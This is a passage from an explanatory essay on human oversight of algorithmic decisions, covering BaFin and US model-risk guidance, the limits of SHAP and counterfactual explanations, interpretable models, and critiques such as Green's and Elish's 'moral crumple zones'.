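| Under 3 percentage points | 900 | Decides automatically | None |
| 3 to under 6 points | 80 | A credit officer approves or rejects the result | 5 minutes each |
| 6 to under 12 points | 18 | The officer checks the input data first | 20 minutes each |
| 12 points or more | 2 | Stops the process and validates the model again | Several days |

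The officers need about 13 hours, not counting the two stopped cases. Spending five minutes on each of the 1,000 applications would take 83 hours and leave no extra time for the unusual ones.

Each threshold leads to a different kind of correction. Among the 80 applications, the officer can correct individual results. Among the 18, she finds six in which a clerk entered a monthly income as an annual one. She corrects the entries, runs the model again and gets the form changed. The two extreme cases both involve applicants who recently became self-employed, a group that hardly appears in the training data. A credit officer can't fix that gap by overriding results, so the bank's validators have to deal with the model itself.

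BaFin does not specify whether one extreme case should halt all lending or only decisions on similar applicants. The bank has to decide this beforehand and plan how to operate during a halt. BaFin asks for such contingency measures at least for business-critical applications. In the example, the bank could return to its established formula for self-employed applicants until the new model has passed validation.

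The bank can also steer the process by moving the thresholds. If officers change 40 of the 80 results they review, the bank should probably lower the first threshold so that people look at more cases. If they change only one, the bank might raise it, but the officers may have changed so few because the model is very good or because they have stopped checking the results properly.

For critical processes, BaFin also considers it useful to define how long people can still intervene and reverse a decision. A bank might wait a day between approving a loan and paying it out, so that an officer who discovers a wrong entry that afternoon can still change the outcome.

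### What people need when they step in

An employee can use a threshold to see that a case needs attention, but not to decide it. BaFin illustrates this with a bank that rates companies' creditworthiness. The bank has an established method that uses quantitative information about each company. It adds a machine-learning process that searches annual reports for keywords that allow conclusions about credit ratings, then combines the two results. If the two results differ significantly, a credit analyst has to compare the machine-learning result with an independent expert assessment and make the final decision.

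The analyst needs to know which keywords affected the classification and how. Suppose the established method rates a manufacturer as sound and the text analysis rates it as weak. With only the two ratings, she can hardly do more than side with the method she generally trusts. If she learns that the word "restructuring" lowered the text analysis's rating, she can read the passage. The company may have finished its restructuring last year and repaid its debts, in which case she can discount the warning. If the decisive words were about the auditor's doubts that the company will survive, she has good reason to distrust the favourable figures.

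BaFin concludes from this that the bank must document the results of training in a form that suits the expert who will use them. The bank does this work while developing the model, and the analyst benefits months later when she has a case to assess. However, a list of the keywords that generally influence ratings doesn't necessarily show which of them determined this manufacturer's rating.

The process view therefore includes explanations, but the bank can limit them to the cases its rules select. An analyst who handles only the discrepancies needs the keywords for the companies involved and may never look at those for other companies.

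BaFin's sanctions-screening example shows another way to involve people. Banks compare payments and customers with sanctions lists to avoid carrying out prohibited transactions. Two compliance employees used to make this comparison independently, and a third joined in if they disagreed. An algorithm now replaces one of the first two, while the other still checks independently and the third still helps resolve disagreements. The bank can use the staff time it saves on these critical cases.

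In this arrangement, an employee judges every transaction, whereas the credit analyst steps in only after a discrepancy. Judging every transaction costs more, but disagreement between the employee and the algorithm is informative as long as the employee works independently. If the screen displays "no match" before she has compared the names herself, her signature may add little to the algorithm's assessment.

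### Errors that both assessments share

The thresholds in the credit example catch an error only if it makes the two assessments differ. If both are wrong in the same way, the gap is small and the case goes through without anyone looking at it. Lowering the threshold from three points to one would not help much, because the gap may be zero.

The effectiveness of sanctions screening depends heavily on whether the algorithm and the employee make their mistakes independently. Suppose, as an invented example, that each misses 10 per cent of the payments that the bank should block. If their misses are independent, both miss 10 in every 1,000 such payments. If they always miss the same payments, 100 in 1,000 pass. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, 55 pass. Their misses could be correlated if both tend to miss names spelled differently from those on the sanctions list. The third employee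 never deals with the payments that both miss, since there is no disagreement to resolve.

The two ratings in BaFin's credit case may share errors too. One uses a company's figures and the other its annual report, and a company that falsifies its accounts will presumably write a report to match. US bank regulators treat such dependence as part of aggregate model risk. In their *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation warn that common assumptions, data or methods can impair several models at once.

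Defenders of the process view can reply that the thresholds are only one of its controls. Ongoing validation includes what the Federal Reserve calls outcomes analysis, in which a bank compares its model's outputs with what later happened. If two models agree because they share a wrong assumption, comparing their predictions with borrowers' actual repayments can reveal the error.

The loan example also illustrates this. Suppose the bank grants all 900 of the loans that it decides automatically, and both estimates put the risk of default at 2 per cent. For 60 of the borrowers the true risk is 20 per cent, because the main employer in their town has closed since the bank collected its training data. The bank expects 18 defaults and gets about 29, which it might attribute to bad luck. Among the 60, however, it expects about one default and gets about 12. If the validators break the results down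 by town, they will notice this difference, and the records of the training data will help them find the cause. The closure might even have triggered a validation earlier, since an economic shock or a systematic change in the input data can be grounds for one.

This remedy is slow, because borrowers may take years to default and the bank goes on lending in the meantime. The bank also never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and it may never discover a prohibited payment that it let through. As a further check, a bank could send a random sample of the automatic cases to an analyst, who would assess them without knowing either estimate. BaFin's procedure doesn't mention such a check.

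Independent review is another part of the reply. BaFin recommends an internal or external audit of the regular evaluation and adjustment process, in addition to the independent check at the start. The Federal Reserve uses the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by objective experts throughout a model's life. These experts need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing and influence in the organisation to bring about changes. These requirements resemble Sterz and colleagues' conditions for an effective overseer, who needs the knowledge that comes with expertise and the power that comes with standing.

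It is easier to find validators who didn't build the model than validators who don't share its builders' assumptions. Validators who use the same customer records and had the same training as the modellers may find the same things plausible. Reviewers are best at uncovering shared errors when they use different data or methods. The reply therefore works for errors that eventually have observable consequences, or that a reviewer with different data or methods would notice, and is weakest for all other errors.

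### Newer guidance and its limits

Since 2021, supervisors have refined parts of this approach without making it a strict set of duties. BaFin's *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025) is guidance on the information and communication technology (ICT) risks of using AI in financial firms. It is meant to help firms apply the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU's law on ICT risk in finance. BaFin describes the guidance as non-mandatory and sets no supervisory expectations in it, but according to an article on Mondaq, supervisors will probably use it as a benchmark anyway. The guidance doesn't cover a model's mathematical method, development or validation, so it doesn't replace the 2021 principles.

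The guidance is more specific about day-to-day operation. Depending on how critical a system is, BaFin recommends complete logs of AI decisions, model versions and training data, as far as data protection law allows. With version control, a firm can trace an error to a particular change and roll the model back. For systems that support critical or important functions, BaFin suggests that firms set thresholds and indicators of malfunction and regularly check whether they work. These checks address a weakness in the three-threshold procedure, since a threshold that nobody crosses may be in the wrong place. BaFin also warns that outside suppliers may change a model without notice, in which case the firm's earlier tests may no longer apply.

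For insurance, the relevant text is the *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management*, which the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) addressed to national supervisors in August 2025. The opinion interprets existing insurance law and creates no new requirements. It does not cover the systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

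EIOPA asks insurers to assess a system's possible impact on customers and the firm, then choose proportionate measures. It says no single measure is enough to make the use of AI responsible, and lists documentation, explainability and human oversight among six complementary areas. Insurers should document the measures that apply throughout a system's life. According to the summary of the opinion in Linklaters' *EU insurance supervisor guides firms on managing AI risks*, they should also keep records of training data, test data and modelling methods so that results can be reproduced and traced.

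EIOPA goes furthest on systems that nobody can fully explain, such as some that process images, video or text. Where no suitable alternative exists, it accepts that insurers may compensate with other measures, such as better data governance or human oversight. This follows from the process view, in which explanation is one control among several. But human oversight is a doubtful substitute if the overseer has nothing to check the output against. A claims handler can compare an estimate of car damage with the photographs, even if nobody can say how the software arrived at it. An unexplained score for suspected fraud is much harder to check, because photographs don't show whether the claimant is honest.

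Insurers remain responsible for systems they buy. If a supplier withholds information to protect its intellectual property, EIOPA wants insurers to limit the resulting risk, for example through contract clauses, external audits or their own tests.

In the United States, the April 2026 guidance replaced a 2011 text that had shaped model-risk management at banks. It keeps the main elements of the process view, including validation, ongoing monitoring and an inventory of models. Documentation gets only a short paragraph, in which the Federal Reserve says it helps keep operations going, track recommendations and exceptions, and repair models. A bank may even use a model before validating it if the business need is urgent, provided it pays closer attention to the model's limitations and considers controls such as restrictions on use.

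The US guidance is also weaker than BaFin's on who should validate models. BaFin insists on someone who was not involved in the original modelling, while the American agencies say the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk management.

The American agencies consider the guidance most relevant to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaches of law. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies regard them as new and rapidly evolving. Banks must decide for themselves how to govern these systems, and the OCC has announced that the agencies will ask for information on how banks use them.

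## The case for explaining each output to the person who decides

When a model recommends refusing a loan application, the credit officer can learn from the bank's validation report how often the model is right about applicants in general, but not whether it is right about this one. This is true however well the bank documents and validates its lending process, which is why some people want the bank to explain each output to the person who decides.

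Even perfect documentation would not show whether a particular output is correct, because the provider writes it before the case arises and can describe only groups of cases. Suppose tests show that 90 in 100 loan refusals at a certain score are justified. If the loan officer accepts all 100, ten wrong refusals stand. If she overrides some at random, she will mostly approve loans that should have been refused. To do better, she needs some fact about the individual case.

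A loan officer often has reason to override a model's refusal, because she has information that the model doesn't use. Suppose an applicant missed three payments last spring because the bank had set up his standing order wrongly. The bank's letter of apology is in his file, but the model uses only the number of missed payments. If the officer learns that this number decided the refusal, she has good reason to override it. If the decisive factor was his short time in his present job, the letter is irrelevant and she can let the refusal stand.

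An explanation also saves time by showing which fields mattered most. An officer with five minutes can verify two fields on a form, but not forty. If she overrides the model, she can also record a specific reason. For example, if she notes that missed payments were the bank's own fault, the bank's validators can look for similar cases. Without a reason, they wouldn't know why she overrode the model.

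The process view already accepts part of this. BaFin wants the analyst who resolves a discrepancy to know which keywords affected the rating. But a threshold selects only the kinds of cases that the bank thought of in advance, and when two models share an error, no discrepancy arises. An officer who sees that a refusal depends on an outdated fact can notice the mistake even if both models agree. Catching such mistakes requires someone to look at every case, though, which the process view was designed to avoid.

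The argument also assumes that the bank can find out why its model produced the output. The officer can follow the branches of a small decision tree herself. For a more complex model, the bank usually relies on a "post-hoc" explanation, in which a separate program feeds altered inputs to the finished model and summarises how it responds. Counterfactual explanations and SHAP are two widely used methods for data in tables.

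### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation names a nearby input that would have changed the result. To produce one for a refused loan, the program takes these steps:

1. It starts from the applicant's data and the refusal.
2. It applies a measure of distance, which the provider has to choose. The measure determines, for instance, whether a year of age counts for more than 1,000 euros of income.
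3. It searches for the smallest change to the data that turns the refusal into an approval.
4. It reports the change, for instance "approved with 200 euros more monthly income".

The size of the change needed to reverse the decision indicates how close it was. If 200 euros more income would have been enough, the officer should check the payslips. If it would have taken 2,000, she may conclude that a small mistake in the income field can't have caused the refusal.

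That conclusion is safe only if the program found the smallest change. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes strong counterfactuals from weak ones. A strong counterfactual is the nearest input with a different result, so every input closer to the applicant's gets the same decision as hers. A weak one is any input with a different result. Programs used in practice produce weak counterfactuals, because they search nearby inputs until the decision changes and then stop. The officer who reads "2,000 euros" therefore can't rule out that the model would also have approved the loan with just 150 euros more.

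### How SHAP divides a score

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, divides a model's score among the input features. It adapts a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint gain among the players of a game. The program replaces reference values for all features with the applicant's values one by one, records how much the score changes each time, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders.

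With two features, there are only two orders. Let v(income) be the average score when income has the applicant's value and savings take values from the reference data, and define the other terms in the same way. Then:

SHAP(income) = ½ × [v(income) − v(none)] + ½ × [v(income and savings) − v(savings)]

SHAP(savings) = ½ × [v(savings) − v(none)] + ½ × [v(income and savings) − v(income)]

The two SHAP values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score in the reference data. The number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature and reaches 1,024 with ten, so programs often estimate the values instead of calculating them exactly.

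Suppose a model gives a score of 10 if income and savings are both high, and 0 otherwise. The applicant has both, and the reference case has neither. The program starts with the reference case and substitutes the applicant's values one at a time. If it substitutes income first, the score stays at 0 and then rises to 10 with savings, so savings gets credit for all 10 points. In the other order, income gets the credit. Averaging the two orders gives each feature 5 points.

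These values depend on the reference data. If half of the reference group have high incomes and, independently, half have high savings, their average score is 2.5. Income and savings then receive 3.75 each, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

### When a correct explanation misleads

Suppose the officer discovers that the savings in the example belong to the applicant's mother. Since SHAP gave savings a value of 5, the officer may expect the score to fall from 10 to 5 without them, but it falls to 0. Although the explanation was correct by its definition, it misled her about how far the score would fall, which is what she needed to know.

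Quite different models can produce the same SHAP values. The following three all give the applicant a score of 10 and, with the same reference case, SHAP values of 5 for income and 5 for savings.

| Model | Score with high income only | Score with high savings only | Score the applicant loses without savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires both | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Adds 5 points for each | 5 | 5 | 5 |
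| Requires only one of them | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Whether the officer should worry about the mother's savings depends on which model the bank uses, and she can't tell from SHAP. This is the main objection to output explanations. A credit officer would naturally read a SHAP value as a prediction of what happens when a feature changes. It isn't defined that way, and some versions of SHAP also report how features interact, but she is unlikely to know the definition.

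The problem extends beyond interactions. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2025) found that neither Shapley values for individual predictions nor LIME, which fits a simple model to the neighbourhood of one case, reliably identifies the features that matter locally, even when the calculations are exact and the features are independent of one another.

An explanation can also describe the model correctly while the model is wrong about the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) argues that, for scientific models, accurate predictions and an explanation that matches the model still don't establish that the model works the way the phenomenon does. An officer who learns that the model lowered an applicant's score because of a postcode still doesn't know whether people in that area repay less often, or why.

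Finally, the provider may not want the overseer to find fault. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues used legal, philosophical and technical arguments to warn against relying on post-hoc explanations when the provider's and overseer's interests conflict. The provider chooses the reference data and the measure of distance, so it can pick ones that make its model look reasonable. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024), Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg considered a remedy in which users or an outside auditor pool many decisions with their explanations and check them for consistency. They derived bounds on how many queries this check needs, and a single overseer with a single explanation can't carry it out.

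### When an explanation carries information

The three models in the table suggest a general test: how much does an explanation reveal about a model, beyond the output itself? Günther and colleagues turned this into a formal definition in their 2025 paper, which is also cited as *Informative Post-hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. It compares two sets of models:

- The recipient begins with all the models that she considers possible, for example all decision trees with at most three levels.
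- Once she knows the output for this applicant, only the models that produce the same output remain. Call this set P.
- Once she also knows the explanation, only the models in P that produce the same explanation remain. Call this smaller set E.

It isn't enough for the explanation to exclude a few odd models. Günther and colleagues call it informative only if E is less flexible than P, and they measure flexibility by what is known as Rademacher complexity. To calculate it, one draws n inputs at random, tosses a coin to label each of them +1 or −1, and looks for the model in the set that fits these arbitrary labels best. In symbols, with x₁ to xₙ as the inputs and σ₁ to σₙ as the labels:

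R(set) = average over all draws of the highest value that any model f in the set reaches for [σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ)] / n

If R(E) is smaller than R(P), the explanation narrows how the model may treat other cases. If the two are equal, the remaining models can fit arbitrary decisions about other people just as well as before.

SHAP passes this test in the income and savings example, where only four kinds of applicants exist. Values of 5 and 5 exclude a model that uses only income, since that model would give 10 and 0. SHAP fails the test if the model may be a decision tree of any depth. SHAP values depend only on the model's average score and on its scores for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant's. A deep enough tree can treat a tiny range of inputs separately from the inputs around it. One can therefore build a tree that gives this applicant the same output and SHAP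 values but produces any chosen decisions about any finite number of other people.

Other methods are similar. An anchor, in the table below, is a rule such as "income under 2,000 euros and no savings", where the model gives the same result for all or most inputs that meet the rule.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient: how the score responds to tiny changes | Any smooth function | The slope is limited and can't change abruptly |
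| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Weak counterfactual | A tree of any depth or any continuous function | The tree's depth is limited |
| Strong counterfactual | – | Always, for the kinds of model above |
| Anchor | A tree of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | The rule has no exceptions, or the tree's depth is limited |

Strong counterfactuals and anchors without exceptions do well because they guarantee something about the model's output across a whole region of inputs. A weak counterfactual adds only one point, and a complex model can behave in any way between that point and the next.

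The result assumes that the program calculates every value exactly and that the provider is honest. Explanations that carry no information under these conditions won't carry more when the program only estimates the values, so the negative findings also apply to the software in use. They hold even if the recipient collects many such explanations. However, the result doesn't establish how much information an informative explanation carries. Every real tree has a limited depth, and the proofs don't show at what depth SHAP stops being useful in practice. What the recipient knows also matters. The bank's model may be simple, but the officer can rely on this only if somebody tells her.

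Günther and colleagues argue that even an explanation of a single decision inevitably reflects the model's behaviour in other cases, because explanation methods probe the model at other inputs. The officer's questions support this. When she asks whether the refusal would stand without the three missed payments, she is asking about an input that differs from the applicant's.

The theory leaves out the person who receives the explanation. An officer may look at the missed payments because SHAP ranked them highest, find the letter of apology and correct a real mistake. The explanation helped her by directing her attention, even if she learned nothing reliable about the model from it. But it could just as easily have directed her attention elsewhere. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine current methods of this kind being appropriate for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses, including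 under the EU AI Act, unless the provider supplies further information.

### Stating where an explanation holds

Most of the same researchers have since proposed a card that the provider could add to each explanation to state which conclusions the recipient may draw from it (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, 2026).

In one example, a 32-year-old who earns 50,000 dollars a year and has 4,000 in her account can't get a loan. The bank's counterfactual explanation is that she would have got it with 14,000 in her account. She plans to earn more and save 5,000 a year for two years. Her plan depends on assumptions the bank has never confirmed. She assumes that having more than 14,000 won't hurt her chances, and that the advice will still apply when she is 34 and earns 55,000. She may also assume that the bank would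 give similar applicants similar advice. With a complex model, any of these assumptions can be false even if the counterfactual is correct.

Because the provider has access to the model, it can check how far they hold. Günther and colleagues did this for a decision tree that they trained on German credit data. The applicant has no savings, and the counterfactual is to open a savings account and put at least 100 Deutschmarks in it. The card adds the following information:

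- The advice remains valid as long as the savings are above 100 marks and the applicant doesn't open a checking account.
- Housing and other loans make no difference.
- Changes in other features, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may lead to another refusal.
- The model refuses similar applicants for the same reason and they would need the same change, provided they are younger than 26.5, have no checking account and have savings below 100 marks.

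The card is addressed to the applicant, but a credit officer could also use it. She might well ask why opening a checking account should put the loan at risk, and pass the question to the people who maintain the model. If the card had only advised saving 100 marks, it would not have prompted her question.

A second card is for a doctor whose software predicts heart disease. The patient is 43, and SHAP gives his age a value of −0.22. A plot of other patients' SHAP values seems to show that risk rises with age, but Günther and colleagues give an example in which a particular patient's predicted risk falls when they raise his age and leave everything else unchanged. This can happen because the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, can also change with age. The card therefore shows the range within which predictions for the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data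 actually change when age changes. The doctor can take the plot as showing how age affects risk if that range is narrow, but not if it is wide.

The cards meet the formal objection, because an explanation with a sufficiently large region of stability is informative by the 2025 definition. They also make the provider responsible for finding out where an explanation fails. But the region may be tiny, in which case the recipient learns from the card only that the explanation is of little use. Each combination of method and purpose needs its own card, and the SHAP card is fairly technical. The cards also don't solve the problem of a provider that doesn't want to be found out, since the provider fills them in.

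It is also unknown whether people understand the explanations. Günther and colleagues leave it to future user studies to test how people interpret them and whether the cards prevent mistakes. A radiologist with a long worklist might skip the card and look only at the number.

### Models simple enough to read

A more radical reply is to give up the complex model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed this in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases, since otherwise it could replace the model, and the overseer doesn't know which cases those are. Rudin therefore wants organisations to use models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules, small decision trees or scoring tables. The model in the savings example is a one-line rule, so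 an officer who could read it would not need SHAP.

Additive models are a less restrictive option. They calculate a separate contribution for each feature and add them up, so an overseer can look at one curve for age and another for income. SHAP works as people expect on these models, because it returns exactly these contributions, measured from their averages. But additivity isn't enough by itself, because Günther and colleagues proved in 2025 that SHAP is uninformative for additive models whose components can be arbitrarily complex. If the curve for age can jump up and down from one month to the next, an overseer can't infer anything about the contribution at 44 from the contribution at 43.

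Rudin denies that readable models generally predict less accurately, the usual argument against them, when the data has meaningful columns such as age or number of previous loans. Her best-known example is a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences, which predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts have used. Günther and colleagues (2025) also mention experiments that produced accurate image classifiers whose slopes change only gradually. Explanations are easier to trust for such classifiers, but nobody could read the classifiers themselves like a list of rules.

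What an organisation loses by using an additive model also depends on what it needs from the model. An additive model can't reproduce the rule that requires both high income and high savings. If all four kinds of applicants are equally common, the best additive approximation gives −2.5 points to those with neither, 2.5 to those with one, and 7.5 to those with both. Every score is off by 2.5 points, but if the bank lends to everyone who scores above 5, it makes the same decisions as before.

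A readable model that makes more errors than a complex one may still leave the organisation with fewer, if overseers catch more of them. Suppose the complex model is wrong in 500 of 10,000 cases and the readable one in 600. If overseers catch 10 per cent of the complex model's errors and 30 per cent of the readable model's, 450 errors remain with the complex model and 420 with the readable one. These figures are invented and leave out correct outputs that overseers override by mistake. A bank can measure the difference in accuracy by training both models on the same data, but it also has to test its staff to find out how many errors they catch.

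For some tasks, no readable model is available. Software that finds bleeding in CT scans uses the brightness of a vast number of image points, and no short list of rules about individual points could replace it. Language models can give reasons for their answers, but these may not be the reasons that produced the answers. In such cases the organisation has to choose between accepting an imperfect explanation, relying on other safeguards and not using the system.

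### Ranking the methods against the AI Act

A provider that keeps its complex model has to choose an explanation method, and the AI Act doesn't name one. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026), Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul compare ten methods that work with any type of model. They translated the Act's provisions into three groups of desirable properties:

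- faithfulness, which means that the explanation names the features that influenced the output and omits none of them;
- robustness, which means that similar cases get similar explanations and that nobody can easily manipulate them;
- complexity, which covers both brevity and level of detail, depending on the provision.

They gave each method between 1 and 5 points for each property, weighted the points by how strongly they think the provision requires it, and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 1. For Articles 13 and 14, SHAP scored 0.88 for faithfulness and 0.80 for robustness, an average of 0.84.

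| Provision | Highest overall scores |
|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 (instructions for use, human oversight) | SHAP 0.84, RuleSHAP 0.70, partial dependence plots 0.65 |
| Article 86 (explanations for affected people) | SHAP 0.80, anchors 0.68, RuleSHAP 0.67 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV (technical documentation) | SHAP 0.76, RuleSHAP 0.73, partial dependence plots 0.70 |

RuleSHAP uses SHAP to choose if-then rules that summarise a model. A partial dependence plot shows how the average output changes with one feature. DiCE, the counterfactual method in the comparison, scored only one out of five for stability because its results can differ between runs.

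SHAP's first place depends on judgements, some of which are disputed. The researchers scored each method relative to the other nine, starting with estimates from ChatGPT and revising all of them based on the literature. They warn that the scores don't prove legal compliance. The order stayed the same when they varied the weights of the legal requirements by up to 0.2, but they didn't vary the points themselves. SHAP received full marks for identifying the features that matter, which Amoukou and Brunel doubt it can do reliably. It received four out of five for stability, but the Explanation Cards paper shows patients of about the same age for whom SHAP gives age a positive value in some cases and a negative value in others.

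The comparison also leaves out models that people can read directly, because it covers only methods for explaining black boxes. A provider could use SHAP, the best-scoring method, and still leave the credit officer with the wrong idea about the mother's savings. Sovrano and colleagues suggest combining methods, with SHAP as evidence in the technical file and simpler rules or trees in the user interface.

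### Judging an explanation by the decision it improves

An overseer needs explanations that lead to better decisions, whereas faithfulness and stability are properties of the explanation itself. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, therefore propose judging explanations by how much they improve a particular decision. This requires specifying the available actions, the unknown fact that matters, and how good or bad each action is depending on that fact.

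The main example is a doctor who has to decide whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Skipping it is worth a fixed amount in between, say 0.5. The value of an explanation can then be measured in three ways, each requiring more knowledge than the last about the people who will use it.

Its theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain by using all the information about the individual case. In an invented example, 40 of 100 patients have the disease. Without information about individual patients, the best policy is to biopsy no one, which is worth 0.5 per patient. The scans divide the patients into two groups of 50, with 35 ill patients in one and five in the other. A doctor who biopsies only the first group achieves 0.7 there and 0.5 in the second, an average of 0.6. No explanation can be worth more than 0.1 per patient to a doctor who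 would otherwise follow the best general policy.

The human-complementary value is the part of this gain that people don't already achieve. An explanation could add the full 0.1 if doctors' choices are unrelated to the two groups, but nothing if doctors already reliably recognise the first group from the scans.

The behavioural value of an explanation is its actual effect on the people who receive it, and it can be negative. The organisation measures it by giving the explanation to some decision-makers and not to others.

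Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation is worthless to a perfect decision-maker. The program computes the explanation from the case data and the model's output, so it adds no new information about the patient. Explanations can only help people who overlook or misjudge something in the data. Designers should therefore find out what people overlook or misjudge, and Guo and colleagues recommend first testing a sample of people without explanations.

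They applied the method to hospital data with chest X-rays. Making full use of the case information was worth about 0.12, a quarter more than the best policy without it. The explanations by themselves provided much less. Examples of similar patients were more informative than SHAP or LIME, but no method added much to what the doctors' decisions already reflected. (Guo and colleagues inferred these decisions from radiology reports by a fixed rule, so they didn't observe real doctors choosing.)

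Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, participants had to recognise fake hotel reviews, which they did badly on their own. Their accuracy rose by 10 percentage points when they saw which words had influenced the model, by 8 points when they saw similar reviews, and by 7 points when the highlighted words were random. Given the margins of error, the three effects may be equally large, so better decisions don't prove that people benefited from the model's reasons. In the other experiment, participants judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations offered almost nothing that people hadn't already noticed, and participants' accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues argue that their calculation would have predicted this before anyone ran the experiment.

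The approach fits the wording of Article 13, which requires enough transparency for operators to use an output appropriately. But the approach is hard to apply where the right answer never becomes known. A bank can check whether explanations helped its officers approve the right loans, but it can't check this for refusals, which are the decisions applicants are most likely to contest.

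## The case that these duties assign responsibility without control

A credit officer may learn from an explanation that a loan refusal was based on an outdated fact and still let it stand, perhaps because only her manager can approve the loan or because the bank judges her by the number of cases she closes. Critics object that explanation and documentation duties do little to help her and may make her position worse. If the applicant complains, the bank can reply that the officer had the file, the explanation and an override button, so the mistake was hers.

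### Green on the oversight of government algorithms

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of public authorities' use of algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. The remaining seven, which include the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, call for "meaningful" human involvement. They suggest that overseers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh other information.

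Green's argument can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments let officials use algorithms that nobody would trust to decide alone, on condition that a person oversees the decisions.
2. This condition protects the public only if overseers can recognise the algorithm's errors and improve on its decisions.
3. Most of the evidence suggests that they cannot do so reliably.
4. The condition nevertheless reassures policymakers and the public, and it puts a front-line employee closest to each decision.

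Governments therefore adopt flawed algorithms without fixing them. When someone is harmed, blame shifts from the agency heads and vendors who chose and built the system to staff who had little say in it.

The argument depends most on the third premise. Besides laboratory research, Green cites evidence from police work and the courts. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently override recommendations to release a defendant, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The policies are also circular because an agency buys an algorithm that predicts better than its staff do, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes, although judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

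In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It required a written list of concerns about the tool to accompany the scores. It upheld the defendant's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is pointless if it may not change any sentence, and that a warning does not make a score that is too unreliable to trust more accurate.

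The argument has two weaknesses. First, not all the evidence supports the third premise. Green acknowledges one evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. Second, the judges who detain people against the algorithm's advice have control and use it badly, so it is fair to hold them responsible. Their conduct supports the claim that oversight protects people poorly, but not the claim that overseers take the blame for things they cannot change. The evidence for the latter claim comes mostly from accidents.

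### Elish on moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that in a highly automated system the nearest human can end up absorbing the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. Her reasoning amounts to this:

1. In a highly automated system, designers, managers and regulators share control over what happens, and the person at the controls has only a limited part of it.
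2. Rules and public expectations have not followed this shift. After an accident, attention goes first to what that person did or failed to do.
3. People do not regard a system as faulty if it worked as designed, even if the design left the person unable to respond well.

Therefore the person at the controls bears more blame than her share of control justifies, and those who shaped the system escape scrutiny.

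Aviation illustrates the last two premises. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, although the autopilot flies most of the route. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be blamed. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the automation handed control to the crew. The aircraft crashed about four minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. The French investigators named training and feedback from the aircraft's systems among the causes, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

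The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 is better documented, because a presidential commission investigated it. A private company ran the plant, and its automation was not AI, but the operators were in much the same position as an overseer under the AI Act. A relief valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining away. No instrument in the control room measured the critical water level directly, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

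The commission found systemic problems and recommended better control-room design, but also wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. The public remembered this version. Elish adds that managers had ignored a recurring fault for weeks and had told workers to test valves and document the tests in ways that saved time and money. The paperwork therefore gave little assurance that the valves were in the right position.

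Three Mile Island supports the critics' point about blame, but it also shows why information matters. The operators had a working override and used it, but because they lacked a reliable reading of the water level, their intervention turned a manageable fault into a meltdown.

Elish chose prominent accidents to illustrate a pattern, so her cases can't show how common it is. She also studied public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians escaped blame, and the public heard of the accidents almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the error to the manufacturer's software.

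### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

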